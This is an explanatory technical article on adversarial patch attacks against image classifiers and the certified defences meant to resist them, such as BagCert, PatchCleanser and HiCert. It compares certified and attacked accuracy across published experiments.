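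These steps can get stuck at a local minimum. Suppose the correct label's lead depends on a single pixel, with a local minimum of 0.1 when the pixel is 0.2 and a lower one of −0.3 when it is 0.9. An attack that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.2 and stops there, so the image is still classified correctly, while an attack that starts at 0.8 reaches 0.9 and causes a misclassification.

Attackers therefore restart from new random values. If 5% of all starts lead to a successful patch, 20 starts have a 64% chance of finding one, and 80 starts have a 98% chance. But if only one start in 1,000 succeeds, 80 starts have an 8% chance. The attacker also has to pick a location, and a 32×32 patch can go in 37,249 places on a 224×224 photograph.

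Voting defences are also hard to attack with gradients, because a small change to a pixel usually changes no vote and the true gradient is therefore zero. In BagCert's training, Metzen and Yatsura replace the step between "no" and "yes" with the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)) when they compute gradients. An attacker can do the same, but the slope of this curve is 0.25 for a vote on the threshold (x = 0), 0.045 at x = 3 and only 0.00005 at x = 10. The votes already close to flipping therefore determine the direction of each step, and the gradient contains almost no information about how to change the confident ones.

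Masking defences choose the final label by comparing the labels of many masked copies, which gives no useful gradient either. An attacker can use the network's scores on the copies instead, but with 36 masks each step takes about 36 times as much computation. It takes less computation to attack the plain network and hope that the patch also gets past the defence. The traffic-sign experiment described earlier used this kind of attack, which left 71% of the images undecided for one network.

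### Defences that only looked robust

The smoothing defence that fell from 78% to 14% was one of two that Chiang and colleagues broke in 2020. The other, digital watermarking, looks for dense areas of pixels that strongly influence the network's error and masks them. Neither defence has a certificate. The attacker could place the patch only in the corners of the image. The ImageNet accuracies under attack were as follows:

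| Defence | Attack takes the defence into account | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | No | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Smoothing | Yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Watermarking | No | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Watermarking | Yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The stronger attacks needed only a small change. For watermarking, Chiang and colleagues ran the defence normally but computed gradients as if it left the image unchanged. The smoothing defence's developers had claimed that it resists this method, but computing gradients through the smoothing step itself worked. So even an attack that takes the defence into account can fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

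One of Chiang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 cannot be the true robust accuracy, because it is higher than the clean accuracy. With the watermarking defense, accuracy was 59.3% under the simple attack with 5×5 patches but 45.3% on clean images. They explain that watermarking always removes part of the image, either the patch or, if there is none, something the network needs. The stronger attack brought accuracy down to 15.6%.

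When they attacked their own certified networks, the gap was small in every test, not just in the one on CIFAR-10 described earlier:

| Dataset and patch | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×2 | 98.5% | 93.9% | 91.6% | 2.3 points |
| MNIST, 5×5 | 92.9% | 66.1% | 62.0% | 4.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.6% | 3.6 points |
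| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 33.9% | 29.1% | 24.9% | 4.2 points |

These networks have no votes or masks to block the gradients, so they are easier to attack than most later defences. On MNIST with 5×5 patches, the attack succeeded on about 87% of the images that the network classified correctly but the bounds could not certify. In the other three rows, the share was between about half and two thirds.

One could measure these gaps more precisely by running the certificate and the attack on the same 400 images and counting those that are neither certified nor successfully attacked. If 4% of the images were undecided in this way, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, compared with about five for a single network's accuracy near 50%.

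### BagCert: attacking where the certificate is weakest

Metzen and Yatsura attacked their CIFAR-10 models with 5×5 patches in 2021. Trying every location would have taken too much computation, so for each image they used the certificate to choose the location and wrong label for which the correct label's lead among the clean votes was smallest. They kept both fixed and took 100 gradient steps of size 0.025, enough for a pixel to cross its whole range two and a half times.

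The attack's objective was the training loss with one setting changed. During training, the loss stops falling once the lead reaches a set share of all votes, which was one half for the best model. An attack with the same setting would get no gradient on images with a lead above one half, because a small reduction in the lead would not change the loss. Metzen and Yatsura removed this problem by raising the attack's limit to the full number of votes.

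The chosen location would be the best one if a patch could flip every vote in reach, but real patches cannot always do that. Suppose a 5×5 patch reaches 121 votes at each of two locations, and the correct label leads among the remaining votes by 90 at the first and 100 at the second. If the best real patch gives the wrong label a lead of 80 among the votes in reach at the first location and 110 at the second, the image is vulnerable only at the second. The attack fails because it chooses the first location, where the correct label's lead among the remaining votes is smaller.

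Across the models, attacked accuracy followed clean accuracy closely, but it did not follow certified accuracy. Models whose votes depend on somewhat larger image regions did better under attack than their certified accuracy would suggest. A comparison of region sizes helps to explain this:

| Side of each region | Votes a 5×5 patch can reach, of 1,024 | Largest share of a region the patch can fill |
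|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 81 | 100% |
| 7 pixels | 121 | 51% |
| 9 pixels | 169 | 31% |
| 11 pixels | 225 | 21% |
| 13 pixels | 289 | 15% |

With larger regions, the certificate is computed as if the attacker controls more votes, but the patch fills less of each region and probably has less influence on each vote. Metzen and Yatsura similarly suggest that larger regions make the votes near the edge of the affected area even harder to flip. If they are right, this assumption of full control lowers certified accuracy the most in the models with the largest regions, and choosing a model by certified accuracy alone could mean rejecting a more robust one.

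However, the close link with clean accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. An attack that did nothing would leave accuracy unchanged, and one that broke few images, or a similar share for every model, would leave the models' ranking nearly unchanged. The pattern is therefore consistent with either a loose certificate or a weak attack. Metzen and Yatsura conclude that narrowing the gap will require both better attacks and better certificates.

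### How large PatchCleanser's gap can be

Xiang and colleagues argue that PatchCleanser does not need to be tested with attacks designed against it, because certified accuracy is already a lower bound on its accuracy under all of them. This holds for anyone who only wants a guarantee, but a lower bound doesn't show how many robust images the certificate misses.

Clean accuracy still gives an upper limit on the gap. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser's figures from 2021 give these limits:

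| Dataset and patch area | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 2% | Vision Transformer | 99.6% | 96.4% | 3.2 points |
| ImageNette, 2% | ResNet | 99.6% | 94.4% | 5.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | Vision Transformer | 98.7% | 89.1% | 9.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | ResNet | 97.8% | 78.8% | 19.0 points |
| ImageNet, 2% | Vision Transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% | 21.8 points |
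| ImageNet, 2% | ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% | 28.6 points |

On ImageNette, few images remain whose robustness an attack could help determine. Even if every uncertified image that the Vision Transformer classifies correctly were robust, a perfect certificate would raise certified accuracy by only 3.2 points. On the full ImageNet, the increase could be up to 21.8 points, or about 10,900 of the 50,000 validation images.

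Running a second, stronger attack on the same images can narrow this range and gives some idea of how reliable the attacks are. In the invented example with 180 undecided images, suppose the second attack takes twice as many steps, tries ten locations instead of one, and leaves 740 survivors instead of 780. At least 40 of the 180 images were then vulnerable, and the gap shrinks to 14 points. If the second attack instead breaks no further images, the undecided ones are more likely to be robust, but both attacks may have the same weakness. For example, trying ten times as many locations will not help much if neither attack is designed to disrupt the second round of masking.

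### HiCert: most uncertified ImageNet images fall

Zhou and colleagues attacked HiCert, one-mask agreement and PatchGuard++ in their 2025 paper. As far as they knew, nobody had run a patch attack on certified detection defences before. They took 500 images from each of ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, enlarged them to 224×224 pixels where necessary, and used patches with sides of 32, 64 and 96 pixels. For each image and patch size, the attack used 80 random starts with 150 steps of size 0.05.

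The attack took its gradients from the undefended network and did not use the warning rules. But Zhou and colleagues checked for warnings after every step, so they tested each image with 12,000 patched versions per patch size. The defence failed on an image if any version produced a wrong answer without a warning. The defence success ratio is the share of images without such a failure, and it corresponds to attacked accuracy. Its lower bound is the certified ratio, the share of all images that are certified, whether or not the network classifies them correctly.

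On ImageNet, the attack defeated one-mask agreement on more than a quarter of the images at every patch size. The rates on the other datasets allow a rough estimate of the undecided share for 32×32 patches:

| Dataset | Certified by one-mask agreement | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.3% | More than 25% | Less than 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% to 79% | At least 18.6% | At most 6.4% |
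| GTSRB | 74.3% | 6.8% to 18.8% | 6.9% to 18.9% |

The GTSRB figures are ranges because the published rates of 6.8% to 18.8% cover all three patch sizes. The lowest rate probably belongs to the smallest patch, which would put the undecided share near 19%. The certified figures come from full test sets and the attack figures from 500 images, so the differences between them could be off by up to four percentage points.

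The one-mask certificate seems fairly tight for this defence on ImageNet. It fails on 30.7% of the images, and the attack broke more than 80% of those. The broken images include the 6.6% of all ImageNet images that the network misclassifies without a warning even when they are not attacked. Leaving these out, the attack still broke about three quarters of the other uncertified images, although it was not designed to avoid the warnings. A perfect certificate for the same warning rule could cover at most about six percentage points more of the images.

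Zhou and colleagues also found that the gap between certified ratio and defence success was smaller on ImageNet than on the simpler datasets, and smaller for small patches than for large ones. They take this to suggest that the theory behind these defences fits complex, realistic images better. But the attack may instead have worked less well on the traffic signs. The network misclassifies only 2.5% of clean signs, compared with 17.5% of ImageNet photographs, which means far fewer signs are vulnerable before the attack begins.

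The results for the largest patches are another reason to suspect that the attack is too weak. A 96×96 patch covers 18% of the image and could hide most of the number on a speed-limit sign. An attacker could paint a "50" over an "80", and if the network also predicts "50" when a mask hides the number, all the copies might agree on the wrong speed and the system would give no warning. Yet the attack failed against one-mask agreement on at least 81% of the GTSRB images at every patch size. It seems unlikely that so many signs are robust to a patch this large.

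HiCert did much better than one-mask agreement. The attack defeated HiCert on fewer than a fifth of the images for every dataset and patch size. In one ImageNet comparison with larger patches, Zhou and colleagues report that HiCert with τ = 0.8 succeeded on 94% of the images, compared with 67.2% for one-mask agreement.

HiCert's gap is small partly because it warns often. With τ = 0.8 and 32×32 patches, it certifies about 94% of all ImageNet images, so at most about 6% can be undecided even if the attack fails on every image. At τ = 1, where it warns about every input, the gap would be zero.

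### Sorting the images one by one

These experiments report aggregate results. Chiang and colleagues average over three networks, Metzen and Yatsura plot one point for each model, and Zhou and colleagues draw curves for each defence. Identifying the undecided images would require both the certificate and attack results for each image.

Such a list would also show any certified images that the attack breaks, an error that totals can hide. Zhou and colleagues found that defence success was higher than the certified ratio in every comparison, as expected. But in the invented example, the 780 images that survived the attack would outnumber the 600 certified images even if the attack had broken 20 of the certified ones.

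As with MajorCert, the certificate can also direct the attack on a particular image. Under one-mask agreement, the attacker needs to try only the masks whose copies get a wrong label. If only one of the 36 copies does, an attacker with a 32×32 patch needs to search only the 1,089 locations under that mask, about 3% of the total, and already knows which wrong label to aim for. If each of the 80 random starts used a new random location, only two or three would be expected to land there. An attack that made all 80 starts under that mask, and pushed the whole image and the other 35 copies towards the known label, would be a much harder test.

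Newer attacks are not always better at reducing the number of undecided images. Zhou and colleagues used a traditional gradient attack partly because recent work mostly concerns attackers who cannot see inside the network or can query it for only a limited number of labels. An attack meant to settle undecided images should use all the information available, including the network's gradients and the certificate's list of weak locations.

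Zhou and colleagues know of no dataset that records which images could be certified at all, and they consider it generally impractical to find out. Exact solvers have produced such records for small networks and one-pixel changes, but they cannot handle large image classifiers.

Researchers could still record how close each failed attack came. Suppose two images survive attacks on BagCert but have no certificate. The best patch found leaves the correct label 60 votes ahead on the first image and one vote ahead on the second. Both are undecided, but a slightly better attack would probably break the second, so it makes sense to spend more attack time there and to try a tighter certificate on the first.
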